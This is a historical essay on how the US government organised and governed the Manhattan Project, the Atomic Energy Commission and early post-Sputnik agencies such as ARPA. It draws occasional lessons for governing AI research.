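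Groves also needed steel, copper and machine tools, which other war programmes wanted too. The War Production Board rationed them by priority rating, with AAA for emergencies, followed by AA-1 to AA-4. *General Priorities Program*, part of the District's own history, records that the project was rated AA-3 in July 1942 and did not get AA-1 until July 1944. Officials kept the general rating in line with other war construction to avoid attracting attention, but let the District assign AAA to particular orders. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *James B. Conant's Interview*, recorded in 1965, Conant argued that getting the AAA rating was one of the project's turning points.

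The government owned the plants, and private companies built and ran them. Stone & Webster, a Boston engineering firm, built the electromagnetic plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and Tennessee Eastman operated it. Union Carbide operated the gaseous diffusion plant a few miles away. DuPont built and operated the plutonium works. The University of California managed Los Alamos, the laboratory in New Mexico where Oppenheimer's staff designed the bombs from the spring of 1943.

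DuPont was reluctant to take part because it doubted the schedule and still resented accusations that it had profiteered in the First World War. It agreed to work for its costs plus one dollar, offered its patents to the government and promised to leave the bomb business after the war. It also insisted on full control of the plutonium plant. Scientists at the University of Chicago's Metallurgical Laboratory, which had developed the reactor, complained that they were becoming little more than a DuPont subsidiary.

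Groves did not have to take the technology from a company, because no company had it. He bought industrial skill to make a product with only one possible customer, so the project needed contracts but did not need the power to license or forbid anything.

### Building before the research was finished

On 5 October 1942 Groves visited the Chicago scientists, who could not agree on a design for the plutonium reactor, and gave them a week to decide. He told them that even a wrong decision was better than none. He also said that time mattered more than money, so they should pursue more than one design if none stood out.

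Groves also had construction of the electromagnetic plant start before its design was final. Engineers arranged the plant's magnets and vacuum tanks in ovals called racetracks. In January 1943 Groves stunned the contractors by demanding a working racetrack of 96 tanks by 1 July and 500 tanks by the end of the year, while the tank design was still changing. Stone & Webster broke ground on 18 February, a month before the final design meeting. Copper was so scarce that the Army borrowed almost 15,000 tons of silver from the Treasury to wind the magnets.

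The plant had no pilot version, so its faults appeared at full scale. In the last months of 1943, tanks leaked, welds failed, and rust and sediment in the cooling oil shorted the magnet coils. Groves shut down the first racetrack on 15 December. The first four racetracks did not run together until April 1944, four months late. By then, Oppenheimer had warned that a bomb would need three times as much material as earlier estimates suggested, so Groves had doubled the size of the plant.

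Gaseous diffusion was in worse trouble. In September 1943 workers started the plant's main building, a U-shaped row of fifty four-storey structures half a mile long, although nobody could yet make an adequate barrier to separate the isotopes. Planners had already cut the plant's task from full enrichment to about 50 per cent, leaving the electromagnetic plant to complete the enrichment. By July 1944 even the British, who had championed the method, had given up on it.

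The project got help from thermal diffusion, a method that Bush and Conant had passed over in 1942. In this method, the lighter isotope drifts towards the hot side of a column of liquid. Philip Abelson, a physicist working for the Navy, was using it to enrich uranium slightly. Roosevelt had kept the Navy out of the bomb project, and Groves knew little about Abelson's progress until Oppenheimer wrote to him in April 1944. Groves then gave a contractor ninety days to bring into operation a plant with 2,142 columns, compared with 100 in Abelson's plant.

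Groves had funded the separation methods as rivals, but they proved most valuable when engineers ran them in series, so that each enriched the product of the one before. The philosopher Toby Ord (2022) notes in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* that the engineers realised only very late in the war how much this would improve efficiency.

The Army put the full-scale plutonium plants at Hanford in Washington State, on nearly half a million acres, because the Tennessee site had too little room and power and was uncomfortably close to Knoxville. Chemists had to scale up by about a billion times their laboratory method for extracting plutonium.

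The extraction worked, but the plutonium was unsuitable for the simplest bomb design, in which a gun fires one piece of material into another. It contained an impurity, plutonium-240, that could start the chain reaction before the pieces had fully come together. Los Alamos therefore had to develop implosion, which uses shaped explosive charges to squeeze a ball of plutonium from all sides. Luckily, its scientists had considered the idea before they discovered the problem.

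Los Alamos exploded a plutonium device in the New Mexico desert on 16 July 1945. The Army dropped a uranium bomb on Hiroshima on 6 August and a plutonium bomb on Nagasaki three days later. Ord calls the short gap between the two bombings remarkable and credits it partly to accurate scheduling, but it is less remarkable because a plutonium device had already been exploded in July.

He also calculates that the uranium route cost about three times as much as the plutonium route and produced fewer bombs. The government could have skipped most of Oak Ridge, but nobody could have known that in 1942. A planner who had foreseen the trouble with plutonium-240 might well have cancelled the plutonium route.

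The project also missed options because it was in a hurry. The Military Policy Committee dropped the centrifuge in November 1942. After the war, small Soviet and American teams made it about fifty times more efficient than the other methods of separating uranium isotopes. Ord thinks the wartime teams settled on a basic design too early and only tinkered with it afterwards.

### What it cost

Published totals differ partly because they stop at different dates. Ord counts $1.83 billion through the end of August 1945, including $76 million for adapting bombers and training their crews. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* gives $1.89 billion through the end of 1945. The Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (2009) gives $2.2 billion for 1942 to 1946, about fifteen times the original estimate of $148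 million for 1942 to 1944.

The historian Alex Wellerstein breaks the Brookings total down by site in *The price of the Manhattan Project* (2013).

| Site or item | Cost to the end of 1945 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge (mainly uranium-235) | $1,188 million | 63% |
| Hanford (plutonium) | $390 million | 21% |
| Special operating materials | $103 million | 5% |
| Los Alamos (bomb design) | $74 million | 4% |
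| Other research and development | $70 million | 4% |
| Government overhead | $37 million | 2% |
| Heavy water plants | $27 million | 1% |

About two-thirds of the money went to building plants rather than running them. Contractors employed a little over 125,000 people at the peak in June 1944, or about one American worker in 500. Many left because of bad working conditions, so about half a million people worked on the project at some point. The Atomic Heritage Foundation estimates that only 6,000 to 10,000 of them were scientists.

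Conversions to today's money vary more than the totals do. Two common figures for the project's cost in 2025 dollars are about $28 billion and $37 billion. The lower one uses a price index for everything the economy produces, which has risen about fourteenfold since the war. The higher one uses consumer prices, which have risen about eighteenfold. The broader index is arguably the better fit because it includes machinery, buildings and government purchases as well as what households buy, and the project spent most of its money on factories.

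Older conversions also depended on the method used. The Congressional Research Service multiplied costs by ten to convert them to 2008 dollars, and Wellerstein multiplied them by about sixteen for 2012 dollars, although consumer prices rose only about 7 per cent between those years.

Comparing the cost with the size of the economy avoids the problem. The Congressional Research Service found that spending peaked at 0.4 per cent of gross domestic product (GDP), the same share as the Apollo moon programme at its peak. The Manhattan Project's share of federal spending peaked at 1 per cent, compared with 2.2 per cent for Apollo, but the war had swollen the rest of the budget. Ord estimates that the whole bomb programme cost about as much as nine days of fighting. Spending more likely peaked in 1944 than in 1946, the year the Congressional Research Service gives. Brookings also puts the peak in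 1944, and Ord finds that half of all the spending occurred that year.

The Congressional Research Service made these comparisons because some policymakers wanted a similar effort for energy research. It doubted that the analogy would help much beyond funding. The Manhattan Project had one clear goal, and the government was the customer. Energy research had several goals that sometimes conflicted, and its products had to sell on a private market.

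### Congress in the dark

Secrecy was a nuisance to the scientists, but it let Groves make decisions with little regard for ordinary politics. As long as the White House backed him, he could count on the money. The War Department funded the project under broad headings in its budget, such as "expediting production", so members of Congress voted for the funds without learning what the money was for.

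Secretary of War Stimson discouraged members of Congress who asked questions or wanted to visit the sites. One was Harry Truman, then a senator leading an inquiry into war spending, who agreed in 1943 not to investigate the plants. He learned the project's details only after he became president in April 1945.

In February 1944 the War Department asked House leaders to fund the project. The Congressional Research Service says they essentially gave it a "blank check" while they "remained completely in the dark". This may be overstated, because according to other accounts Stimson told them the money was for an atomic bomb. Senate leaders had a similar briefing in June. The rest of Congress approved about $2 billion without debating the project, although three decades earlier the House had refused $5,000 for Taft's aviation commission.

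### Soviet espionage

The same secrecy did not keep information from the Soviet Union. In September 1941 John Cairncross, private secretary to a British minister, sent Moscow a summary of the MAUD report at about the time American scientists were learning of its findings. Soviet physicists had considered only reactors that mixed the uranium evenly with the material that slows neutrons, and had wrongly concluded that a reactor would need enriched uranium. In March 1943 they learned from spies that natural uranium would work, and that a reactor would produce plutonium for a bomb.

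Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist who came to Los Alamos with the British team in August 1944, passed on detailed documents about implosion. David Greenglass, a machinist, and Theodore Hall, a physicist, also supplied information from the laboratory. The public learned of a fourth Los Alamos spy, Oscar Seborer, only decades later, through a *New York Times* article that InsideHook's *New Report Unmasks Fourth Spy at Manhattan Project* summarises.

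Few of the people who spied on the project for the Soviet Union wanted money. The Soviets were American allies at the time, and their recruiters found that appeals to the good of the world worked better than offers of payment.

The Soviets learned some things about the project without spies. Soviet physicists guessed that an American bomb project existed when prominent names disappeared from the scientific journals. In August 1945, days before the war ended, the American government released Smyth's official account of the project, which accidentally included a sentence about a technical problem with reactors. The government removed the sentence from the second release, but Soviet readers found it by comparing the two versions line by line.

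Historians often estimate that espionage saved the Soviet programme one or two years. Ord argues from this record that even an AI developer with security as tight as Los Alamos's should expect its key ideas to reach rivals within about two months to two years. He concludes that such a developer cannot build a powerful system first and leave safety research until the end. He concedes that the Soviet case may be unusual, since Moscow had invested heavily in spy networks and could recruit from communist groups abroad.

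His evidence also shows that stolen ideas are of limited use. The Soviet Union received thousands of pages of documents but did not test a bomb until 1949, four years after the United States. It was particularly short of uranium, and capturing some in Germany sped up its first plutonium reactor by about a year.

### Germany's failure and dissent inside the project

Fear of a German bomb had started the American programme, but the Allies at first did little to find out how far Germany had got. The United States made a large effort only after the Normandy landings, when it sent investigators ahead of the advancing troops. In November 1944 this mission, codenamed Alsos, found papers in Strasbourg that showed Germany had no bomb and was not close to one. According to Gosling, the German programme had foundered by mid-1942 and never got beyond the laboratory.

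German physicists had wrongly concluded from their measurements that graphite was unsuitable for a reactor, so they depended on heavy water from a plant in occupied Norway, which the Allies repeatedly sabotaged. They also used an inefficient arrangement of uranium and did not try a better one until February 1945, weeks before Allied troops arrived.

The news from Strasbourg did not slow the work at Oak Ridge, Hanford or Los Alamos. The United States was still fighting Japan, and the plants were starting to produce bomb material. Arjun Makhijani, a critic of nuclear weapons policy, points to fragmentary evidence that senior planners had expected to use the first bomb against Japan since at least May 1943, when the Military Policy Committee discussed a target. That helps explain why Germany's failure to build a bomb gave them no reason to stop. It doesn't prove that the fear of Germany was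 insincere, because the Allies could have wanted a bomb to deter Hitler without planning to use it against him.

The money already spent may have added to the pressure to use the bomb. Szilard recalled James Byrnes, soon to be Truman's secretary of state, saying that Congress would want to know what it had got for $2 billion. Ord calls this a terrible reason.

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist on the British team, left Los Alamos in December 1944 after learning that Germany had abandoned its bomb effort. He had joined because he thought only an Allied bomb could deter a German one. He is usually described as the only scientist who quit the project on grounds of conscience. In a 1985 essay, he recalled that some colleagues stayed out of scientific curiosity, some hoped the bomb would save American lives in the war with Japan, and others feared for their careers.

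The scientists had little say over how the government would use the bomb. In 1941 Roosevelt had reserved nuclear policy for a small political group, and Bush had told the researchers not to discuss or suggest policy. Ord considers this a large mistake because the scientists were doing much of the most insightful thinking about nuclear policy. In 1944 Bohr, hoping to prevent an arms race, urged Roosevelt and the British prime minister, Winston Churchill, to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb before using it, but Churchill rejected the idea outright.

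Organised dissent came mainly from Chicago, where the laboratory had finished most of its work for Hanford. In June 1945 seven scientists there, led by the physicist James Franck, sent the War Department the Franck Report. They argued that the United States could not keep its monopoly for more than a few years, and that a surprise attack on Japan would destroy the trust needed for international control and set off an arms race. So they proposed demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island first.

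That month Oppenheimer, Fermi, Lawrence and Arthur Compton, the scientists advising the government's Interim Committee on the bomb, considered a demonstration but reluctantly concluded that none was likely to end the war. On 17 July Szilard and 69 others from the project signed a petition, which never reached Truman, asking him not to use the bomb until Japan had seen the full terms of surrender and had a chance to accept them.

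## From the Army to the Atomic Energy Commission, 1945–1975

Roosevelt had approved the Manhattan Project in private, and no statute established who would own its plants or run its laboratories after the war. When Japan surrendered in August 1945, Groves expected a largely civilian commission to take over soon. According to the Department of Energy, he meant to "hold the line" until then. He kept the plants sound and their staff in place, and finished construction already under way. He had to do this for sixteen months because politicians, officers and scientists could not agree on who should control atomic energy in peacetime.

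### The Interim Committee's bill

Work on a peacetime law began before the first bomb test. In May 1945 Stimson, with Truman's approval, formed a small committee to advise on the use of the bomb and on what should follow. Its members included Byrnes, Bush, Conant and Karl Compton. Stimson named it the Interim Committee because he expected Congress to create a permanent body once the project was no longer secret.

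Lawyers at the War Department drafted the committee's bill, and on 3 October Truman asked Congress to pass it quickly. Representative Andrew May of Kentucky and Senator Edwin Johnson of Colorado sponsored it. The May–Johnson bill proposed a commission with nearly complete control over atomic research and production. The commissioners would work part-time and leave daily management to an administrator, and the bill did not reserve these posts for civilians.

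May sent the bill to his own Military Affairs Committee, which held hearings on 9 October, six days after Truman's message. Groves, Bush and Conant testified that the commission needed such sweeping powers and that only government control could prevent misuse of atomic energy, Gosling writes. Lawrence and Fermi found the bill acceptable, as did Oppenheimer, with some misgivings.

### The scientists' campaign and the McMahon bill

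Many of the scientists who had worked under these men disagreed. They had put up with Army secrecy during the war, and those at Chicago and Oak Ridge thought the bill would make it permanent. According to the Nuclear Museum, the Chicago group recruited a law professor, Edward Levi, who argued that the government should not settle by law how research is best done.

About thirty scientists went to Washington between October and December 1945 to give interviews, make speeches and lobby members of Congress. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), a study of early attempts to govern nuclear weapons, credits such scientists with far more influence than their numbers would suggest. Few people in Washington understood the bomb, and the public regarded its makers with something like awe. The scientists also had a simple argument, that soldiers should not run a whole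 field of science in peacetime.

In the Senate, Arthur Vandenberg, a Michigan Republican, held up the May–Johnson bill, and Truman withdrew his support as the bill lost backing. Brien McMahon, a Connecticut Democrat, won the chairmanship of a new Senate committee on atomic energy and introduced a substitute on 20 December. Under his bill, commissioners would work full-time and the military would have little part in their decisions. Gosling reports that Groves objected to both provisions and thought part-time posts would attract more eminent people. Groves also considered the bill's security rules weak.

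News of a Soviet spy ring in Canada broke in February 1946 and nearly reversed the scientists' gains. It revived support for military control and made it harder to defend a bill that encouraged the release of information. Zaidi and Dafoe write that Groves may have been the confidential source for some of these reports, but that the leak could also have come from the FBI or elsewhere in the Justice Department. Groves later played down the importance of the spying.

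Senators made major changes to McMahon's bill, adding a formal channel for the armed forces and much stricter controls on information. The Senate passed the bill on 1 June, and the House passed its version by 265 votes to 79 on 20 July, according to *United States Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, an encyclopedia entry. Truman signed the compromise on 1 August.

Civilians won control of the commission, but the usual summary that they defeated the Army is less accurate about secrecy. The scientists had complained about the May–Johnson bill's penalties for security breaches, and the law that replaced it allowed the death penalty for passing atomic secrets with intent to injure the United States.

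### What the Atomic Energy Act set up

In the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, Congress declared that the large-scale release of atomic energy was now practical. It also acknowledged that nobody could yet determine how civilian uses would affect society, and that the law would have to be revised from time to time. Congress therefore regulated the power industry, which was still unproven, in the same statute as a weapon that already worked.

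The act made the new Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) the owner of all "fissionable material" in the country, chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium. The AEC also owned every plant able to produce enough of it for a bomb within a reasonable time. Contractors could operate the plants, as they had during the war. Hospitals and researchers could obtain material from the commission, but never enough for a weapon. Private companies could still mine uranium, but they needed a licence to transfer the ore after mining it.

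These rules were meant to stop anyone else from making a bomb and to stop any company from monopolising a source of energy that taxpayers had paid to develop. They took almost nothing from existing owners, since the Manhattan District already held the plants and the material. A government that tried to nationalise an established private industry would face very different opposition and owe much more compensation.

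The president appointed the five commissioners with the Senate's consent. They could hold no other job, a rule meant to prevent them from working for anyone with an interest in their decisions. After an initial two-year period, they would serve staggered five-year terms, so a new president could not replace them all at once. The president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. A general manager, also appointed by the president, ran the organisation under their direction.

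The act barred the armed forces from making atomic weapons without the president's authorization. The commission took over the existing bombs and could build more only with the president's express consent, renewed at least once a year. The president could also order the commission to deliver weapons to the armed forces.

To keep the commission from neglecting defence, Congress created a Military Liaison Committee of representatives from the War and Navy Departments. The commission had to consult the committee on any matter that the committee considered related to military uses. If the committee objected to a decision, it could appeal to the secretary of war or the secretary of the navy, and either could take the dispute to the president, but the military had no veto. The military also kept some of its wartime work. The Atomic Energy Commission (1947) said in its first report that operations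 "essentially military in character" would stay under military jurisdiction.

Congress also wanted to avoid another programme that most of its members knew nothing about. It set up a Joint Committee on Atomic Energy of nine senators and nine representatives, with no more than five in each group from the same party. The commission had to keep the committee "fully and currently informed", and the committee received every bill that mainly concerned atomic energy. Congress authorised whatever sums might be necessary. It could still keep part of the budget secret by letting the commission account for some of its spending simply by certifying it.

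The patent rules were unusually severe. The act revoked existing patents on inventions useful only for weapons or for producing fissionable material, compensated their owners, and barred new ones. Anyone who made an invention useful for either purpose had to report it to the commission, normally within 60 days, or describe it in a patent application. For civilian inventions, the commission could force a patent owner to license others for a royalty. Congress wanted to prevent private inventors from holding up the weapons programme or controlling the future power industry.

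A less famous provision required the commission to report to the president on the estimated social, political, economic and international effects of any new commercial use of atomic energy before licensing it. The president would send the report to Congress, and the commission then had to wait until Congress had been in session for 90 days. This gave Congress a chance to legislate before an industry had grown up around the technology.

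### Restricted Data

McMahon's original bill had a section called "Dissemination of Information", which directed officials to release atomic knowledge "with the utmost liberality". The final law replaced it with a section called "Control of Information", according to Wikipedia's *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*.

The new section created a legal category called Restricted Data. It covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, and using that material to generate power, except data that the commission judged safe to publish. Under ordinary classification, by contrast, information stays open until an official marks it secret. Lawyers later called Restricted Data "born secret" because the definition made no exception for a private scientist who worked out the same facts without government help.

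The criminal penalties were narrower than the definition of Restricted Data. Prosecutors had to show that a person who disclosed it intended to harm the United States or help a foreign nation, or had reason to believe the data would be used that way. The attorney general had to direct each prosecution personally. But the act also controlled access through employment. Contractors could not give anyone access to Restricted Data until the FBI had investigated that person's character, associations and loyalty, and the commission had approved the result.

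The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 and the 1954 act that replaced it are the only American laws to have created this kind of system for restricting information on a whole subject. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) calls this system a reasonable precedent for classifying AI research, but predicts that such a scheme would face a serious free-speech challenge.

The rules on Restricted Data quickly caused trouble with Britain, whose scientists had supplied the estimates that helped launch the American project. The act prohibited exchanges with other countries about industrial uses until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed, and it also cut Britain off from weapons information. Roosevelt and Churchill had agreed during the war to keep cooperating, but most American policymakers didn't know about the agreement because it was secret. Zaidi and Dafoe write that even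 Truman did not know of it at first, and ignored it when he found out. Britain built its own bomb and tested it in October 1952.

### The Baruch Plan

While Congress debated the domestic law, the administration was proposing to give up the American monopoly. In March 1946 a State Department committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal published a plan, written mainly by Oppenheimer, for an international authority that would own the world's uranium mines and run every nuclear activity that could lead to a weapon. Countries could operate only the less dangerous facilities, and the United States would hand over its bombs in stages.

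Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Truman had chosen partly because conservatives in Congress trusted him, revised the plan and presented it to the United Nations in June. He added swift punishment for violators, which no great power could veto. He also wanted a survey of Soviet uranium resources as a first step. The Soviet Union proposed instead that countries ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months. In December ten members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for Baruch's plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which everyone understood as a veto.

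Zaidi and Dafoe call this failure "overdetermined", meaning that any one of several causes would probably have been enough. Any inspections thorough enough to reassure the United States would have exposed Soviet plants to attack. A transition in stages favoured the country that already had bombs, since it could learn its rival's secrets and then withdraw. Stalin had committed himself to a Soviet bomb, and many of the plan's American supporters would accept international control only if they had to give up little for it. Zaidi and Dafoe acknowledge that the evidence on the Soviet side is thinner.

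According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Boudreaux and colleagues offer a different interpretation, that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it saw the plan as an attempt to lock in American dominance. This interpretation fits the dispute over stages and does not assume that either side misunderstood the other.

Secrecy also made the American discussion worse. Groves predicted that the monopoly would last many years, partly because he believed the United States and its partners controlled nearly all the world's good uranium ore. He treated the effort to buy up that ore as a state secret, so others could not examine his reasoning. Bush and Conant had warned in 1944 that a rival might catch up within four years, but Groves's secrecy rules kept them from arguing the point openly. The Soviet test of 1949 showed that Bush and Conant were closer to the truth.

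The armed forces were little better informed. In January 1946 military planners assumed they would need 196 atomic bombs for a war with the Soviet Union. At the end of that year the United States had about seven. When Lilienthal, by then the AEC's first chairman, told Truman in 1947 how few bombs there were, the president was visibly shocked.

Yet Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better information would have saved international control, because it would not have removed the conflict of interests. Their evidence that secrecy led to bad planning is stronger than their evidence that it made the negotiations fail. They also think the domestic fight did some damage by dividing the scientists and taking up time they could have spent improving the international plan.

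### The science office that closed

The AEC took over the Manhattan District's plants, laboratories and contracts on 1 January 1947. Bush's wartime research office, the OSRD, closed at the end of that year. It had spent $536 million between 1941 and 1946, mostly through contracts with universities and companies.

The OSRD was created by executive order, and Bush intended it to be temporary. It also owned little that the government had to look after. When its contracts ended, the researchers could return to their ordinary work, and the Navy and the National Institutes of Health took over some of the research. Oak Ridge and Hanford were harder to close because they held dangerous material and employed thousands of people, and because the government wanted more bombs.

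Bush did want a permanent body for basic research, and in July 1945 he proposed one in a report to Truman, *Science, the Endless Frontier*. He wanted scientists to govern the agency through a part-time board that would choose its director. Senator Harley Kilgore of West Virginia, who had his own plan, wanted the president to appoint the director, the government to own patents on the research it funded, and the money to reach more parts of the country.

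Congress passed a bill close to Bush's model in 1947, but Truman vetoed it because it gave public money to people he had too little control over. In May 1950 he signed a compromise that created the National Science Foundation, with a part-time board and a director the president appointed. Its first annual appropriation was $225,000, compared with the $167 million the OSRD had received in 1945.

The main question in the disputes over both atomic energy and basic science was whether part-time experts or full-time officials answerable to the president should be in charge. Congress settled the atomic energy dispute in less than a year but took five years to settle the one over basic science. Atomic energy seemed more urgent because everyone could see what the bomb did, and the plants that made it needed an owner. The case for basic research depended on discoveries nobody had made yet, and delay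 caused no visible emergency.

### Private reactors and the split of 1974

Under the 1946 act, a private company could not realistically own a nuclear power station, because uranium reactors produce some plutonium and the law prohibited licences for any commercial use that produced it. Lilienthal wanted to develop nuclear power, but coal was cheap and utilities were not interested at first, according to Wikipedia's *United States Atomic Energy Commission*. The commission concentrated on weapons, and in November 1952 it tested its first hydrogen bomb.

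President Dwight Eisenhower proposed international cooperation on civilian atomic energy in his "Atoms for Peace" speech of December 1953. The following August, Congress replaced the 1946 law with the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which let companies own and operate reactors under licence from the AEC. The commission, which built bombs and reactors, now also regulated private companies. The act had separate sections on construction permits, on changing or revoking a licence, and on hearings and review by the courts (Congress, 1954). The government kept ownership of the nuclear fuel for another decade.

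Congress expected the Atomic Energy Commission both to regulate the safety of nuclear companies and to help them succeed. These duties conflicted, because strict safety rules could raise costs and delay the industry the commission was trying to establish. In 1956 a group of utilities applied to build an experimental reactor near Detroit. The commission's safety advisers said there was not enough evidence that it could run safely at that site. The commission granted a construction permit anyway, on the understanding that the builders would settle the open questions before the reactor ran. A labour union challenged the permit, and the Supreme Court upheld it in 1961.

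Congress responded to the Detroit case in 1957 by requiring the commission to publish its safety advisers' reports on reactor applications. The same law gave the industry a large subsidy. Private insurers would not take on the full risk, so the law limited the industry's liability for an accident to $560 million, most of which the government would cover.

The Joint Committee could not easily correct this conflict because it shared the interest in expansion. It "played a significant role in encouraging peaceful uses of atomic energy", according to Stanford Libraries' *Joint Committee on Atomic Energy*. Its members knew the subject better than anyone else in Congress, and many had spent years supporting the programme they oversaw.

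Utilities ordered many large reactors in the late 1960s, and more people began living near one. Critics questioned whether emergency cooling systems would work and whether the commission's radiation limits were strict enough. In 1971 a federal appeals court found that the AEC had not properly applied a new environmental law when it licensed reactors. The commission then had to review plants already under construction.

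The oil embargo of October 1973 gave politicians a separate reason to reorganise. They wanted one agency to develop all forms of energy, and the AEC had most of the government's energy laboratories. Moving those laboratories into a new agency would also separate them from the licensing staff, as the commission's critics had asked. President Gerald Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act in October 1974, and the AEC ceased to exist in January 1975.

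The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over regulating civilian reactors and materials. Mark and Scher offer it as one possible model for licensing AI. The Energy Research and Development Administration received the research programmes and the nuclear weapons plants, and became part of the new Department of Energy in 1977, the year Congress abolished the Joint Committee. For two decades after companies gained the right to own reactors, the same agency had both promoted reactors and judged their safety.

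## Sputnik and the founding of ARPA and NASA, 1957–1961

On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. It was an aluminium sphere 22 inches across that weighed about 180 pounds and sent out a steady radio beep. Within a year the United States had two new institutions for space, the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) inside the Defense Department and the civilian National Aeronautics and Space Administration (NASA). Roosevelt had approved the atomic bomb project in secret, relying on calculations that few people could judge. Sputnik, by contrast, was public proof that a satellite could work, since anyone with a suitable radio could hear it.

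### What Washington knew before the launch

A satellite stays up because a rocket has accelerated it sideways so fast that it falls around the earth instead of onto it. A rocket that powerful can also serve as an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which carries a nuclear warhead from one continent to another. The American and Soviet governments therefore watched each other's satellite plans for clues about missiles.

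In 1946 Project RAND, a research group working for the Air Force, found that a satellite was feasible and predicted that the first one might affect world opinion as much as the atomic bomb had. The Air Force paid for some small studies over the next eight years, but nobody ordered a launch. In October 1954 an international council of scientists meeting in Rome called for launching satellites during the International Geophysical Year. This was a joint study of the earth by nearly 70 countries, planned for July 1957 to December 1958. The White House announced in July 1955 that the United States would launch a satellite, and the Soviet Union soon made the same promise.

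President Eisenhower's administration then chose the Naval Research Laboratory's Vanguard rocket over the Army's offer to use its existing Redstone missile. Vanguard would take a year longer because two of its stages were still in development, but it was unclassified, would carry better instruments and would not disrupt the more urgent work on missiles. Eisenhower also wanted to establish that any country could fly over another in space, and a scientific satellite was an inoffensive way to set a precedent for the spy satellites that would follow.

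Some of his advisers thought speed mattered more. One of them, Nelson Rockefeller, wrote in May 1955 that, with so much prestige at stake, this was "a race that we cannot afford to lose". Eisenhower was not persuaded, and a year later he told the National Security Council that he had never been very enthusiastic about the satellite but could not back out.

According to Ryan and Keeley's *Sputnik and US Intelligence* (2017), American intelligence followed the Soviet programme fairly well. In December 1955 analysts formally estimated that the Soviet Union could orbit a simple satellite by 1958. In March 1957 they estimated that it could do so that year and would probably try hard to be first. Evidence about the launch date was much weaker. In July the director of central intelligence, Allen Dulles, wrote that his analysts could not say when a launch was likely. A CIA report of 30 September,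 four days before Sputnik, gave the impression that a launch was not imminent.

Whether the CIA's warning about Sputnik was a success is still in dispute. The CIA's *Sputnik* (2017) holds that the launch stunned the public and the press but not the policy and intelligence communities. The National Security Archive's *Starting to Crack a Hard Target* (2020) counts Sputnik and the first Soviet ICBM tests among the breakthroughs that the United States missed. The two accounts differ partly over what a warning has to contain, since the CIA was right about the year but had no firm date. *Sputnik* was published in the agency's own journal, but it also quotes Herbert Scoville, a senior CIA scientist, who told trainees in 1961 that the agency had "guessed right, but still did not succeed", because it had too few hard facts to make anyone act.

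By 1957, people Eisenhower trusted had thought for at least two years that a satellite launch was near, and had told him that the Soviet Union might launch one first. The only result had been a science project in a navy laboratory.

### Eisenhower's calm and the public alarm

At a press conference on 9 October, Eisenhower said that Sputnik did not raise his apprehensions "one iota". He said that he had never treated the American satellite programme as a race, and that combining it with the military programmes would have allowed an earlier launch but harmed both science and missile work.

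Eisenhower had another reason, which he could not give publicly. The U-2, a secret spy plane that had been photographing the Soviet Union since 1956, had shown him that Soviet missile builders were not far ahead. In November Dulles advised him to reveal that the United States could photograph Soviet missile sites, but he refused. He also believed that Moscow hoped to weaken the American economy by provoking repeated crises that would each lead to a larger military budget. Sputnik had also helped him by setting a precedent he wanted, since it crossed many countries and none objected.

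None of this reassured the public. Many Americans had dismissed a Soviet claim in August that it had tested an ICBM, but Sputnik made the claim believable. On 3 November a second Sputnik, weighing 1,120 pounds, carried a dog into orbit. On 6 December the rocket in the first attempt to launch a Vanguard satellite exploded on the launch pad. Senator Stuart Symington demanded a special session of Congress and a "missile czar". Lyndon Johnson, the Democratic leader in the Senate, joked that the better American satellite Eisenhower had promised might come with chrome trim and automatic windshield wipers.

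Sputnik was what political scientists call a focusing event, a sudden, visible event that puts a problem on the political agenda. It also gave an opening to people who already had solutions. In 1954 a House subcommittee had recommended that the secretary of defense run a programme of basic research outside the armed services. In 1956 James Killian, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had told senators that new weapons no longer fitted the traditional division of work between the services, and that the country needed more basic research and more scientists.

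Eisenhower met a group of his scientific advisers on 15 October. They shared his view that Sputnik mattered little, but warned that the Soviet Union could overtake the United States in science within ten or twenty years. They also urged him to appoint a science adviser, and he replied that he had often felt the need for one. On 7 November he announced that Killian would take the post. A President's Science Advisory Committee of outside experts supported Killian, and neither the post nor the committee required a new law.

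### ARPA, an agency by directive

Neil McElroy, who had run the soap company Procter & Gamble, became secretary of defense five days after the launch. The Army, Navy and Air Force each had rockets and presented him with a plan for space. The Army and Air Force both claimed the whole mission. The Navy, which had little chance of getting it alone, proposed a joint organisation.

Some outsiders wanted to revive the Manhattan Project. Charles Thomas, the president of the chemical company Monsanto, and Ernest Lawrence, who had led the electromagnetic work on uranium, discussed that option with McElroy, who rejected it as infeasible in peacetime. In the same conversation, they pressed for a strong research agency reporting directly to the secretary. McElroy, who had set up a small research group of that kind at Procter & Gamble, liked the idea.

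On 20 November McElroy told Congress he planned an agency for satellites, missile defence and the "vast weapon systems of the future". The armed services were appalled, because they expected to lose money to the new agency and feared that whoever developed a weapon would influence which service got to use it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, who headed the services, formally recorded their disagreement. The Air Force told McElroy he had no legal power to let the agency sign contracts or build laboratories. In December the Air Force created its own directorate for space and missile defence, but McElroy forced it to reverse the decision.

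McElroy prevailed because Eisenhower supported him. Eisenhower, a former general, had long been angry about rivalry between the services, and the Army and the Air Force were then developing two nearly identical medium-range missiles. In his State of the Union message of 9 January 1958, he said that whatever the truth about harmful rivalries, "America wants them stopped", and he endorsed a single organisation for satellite and anti-missile work.

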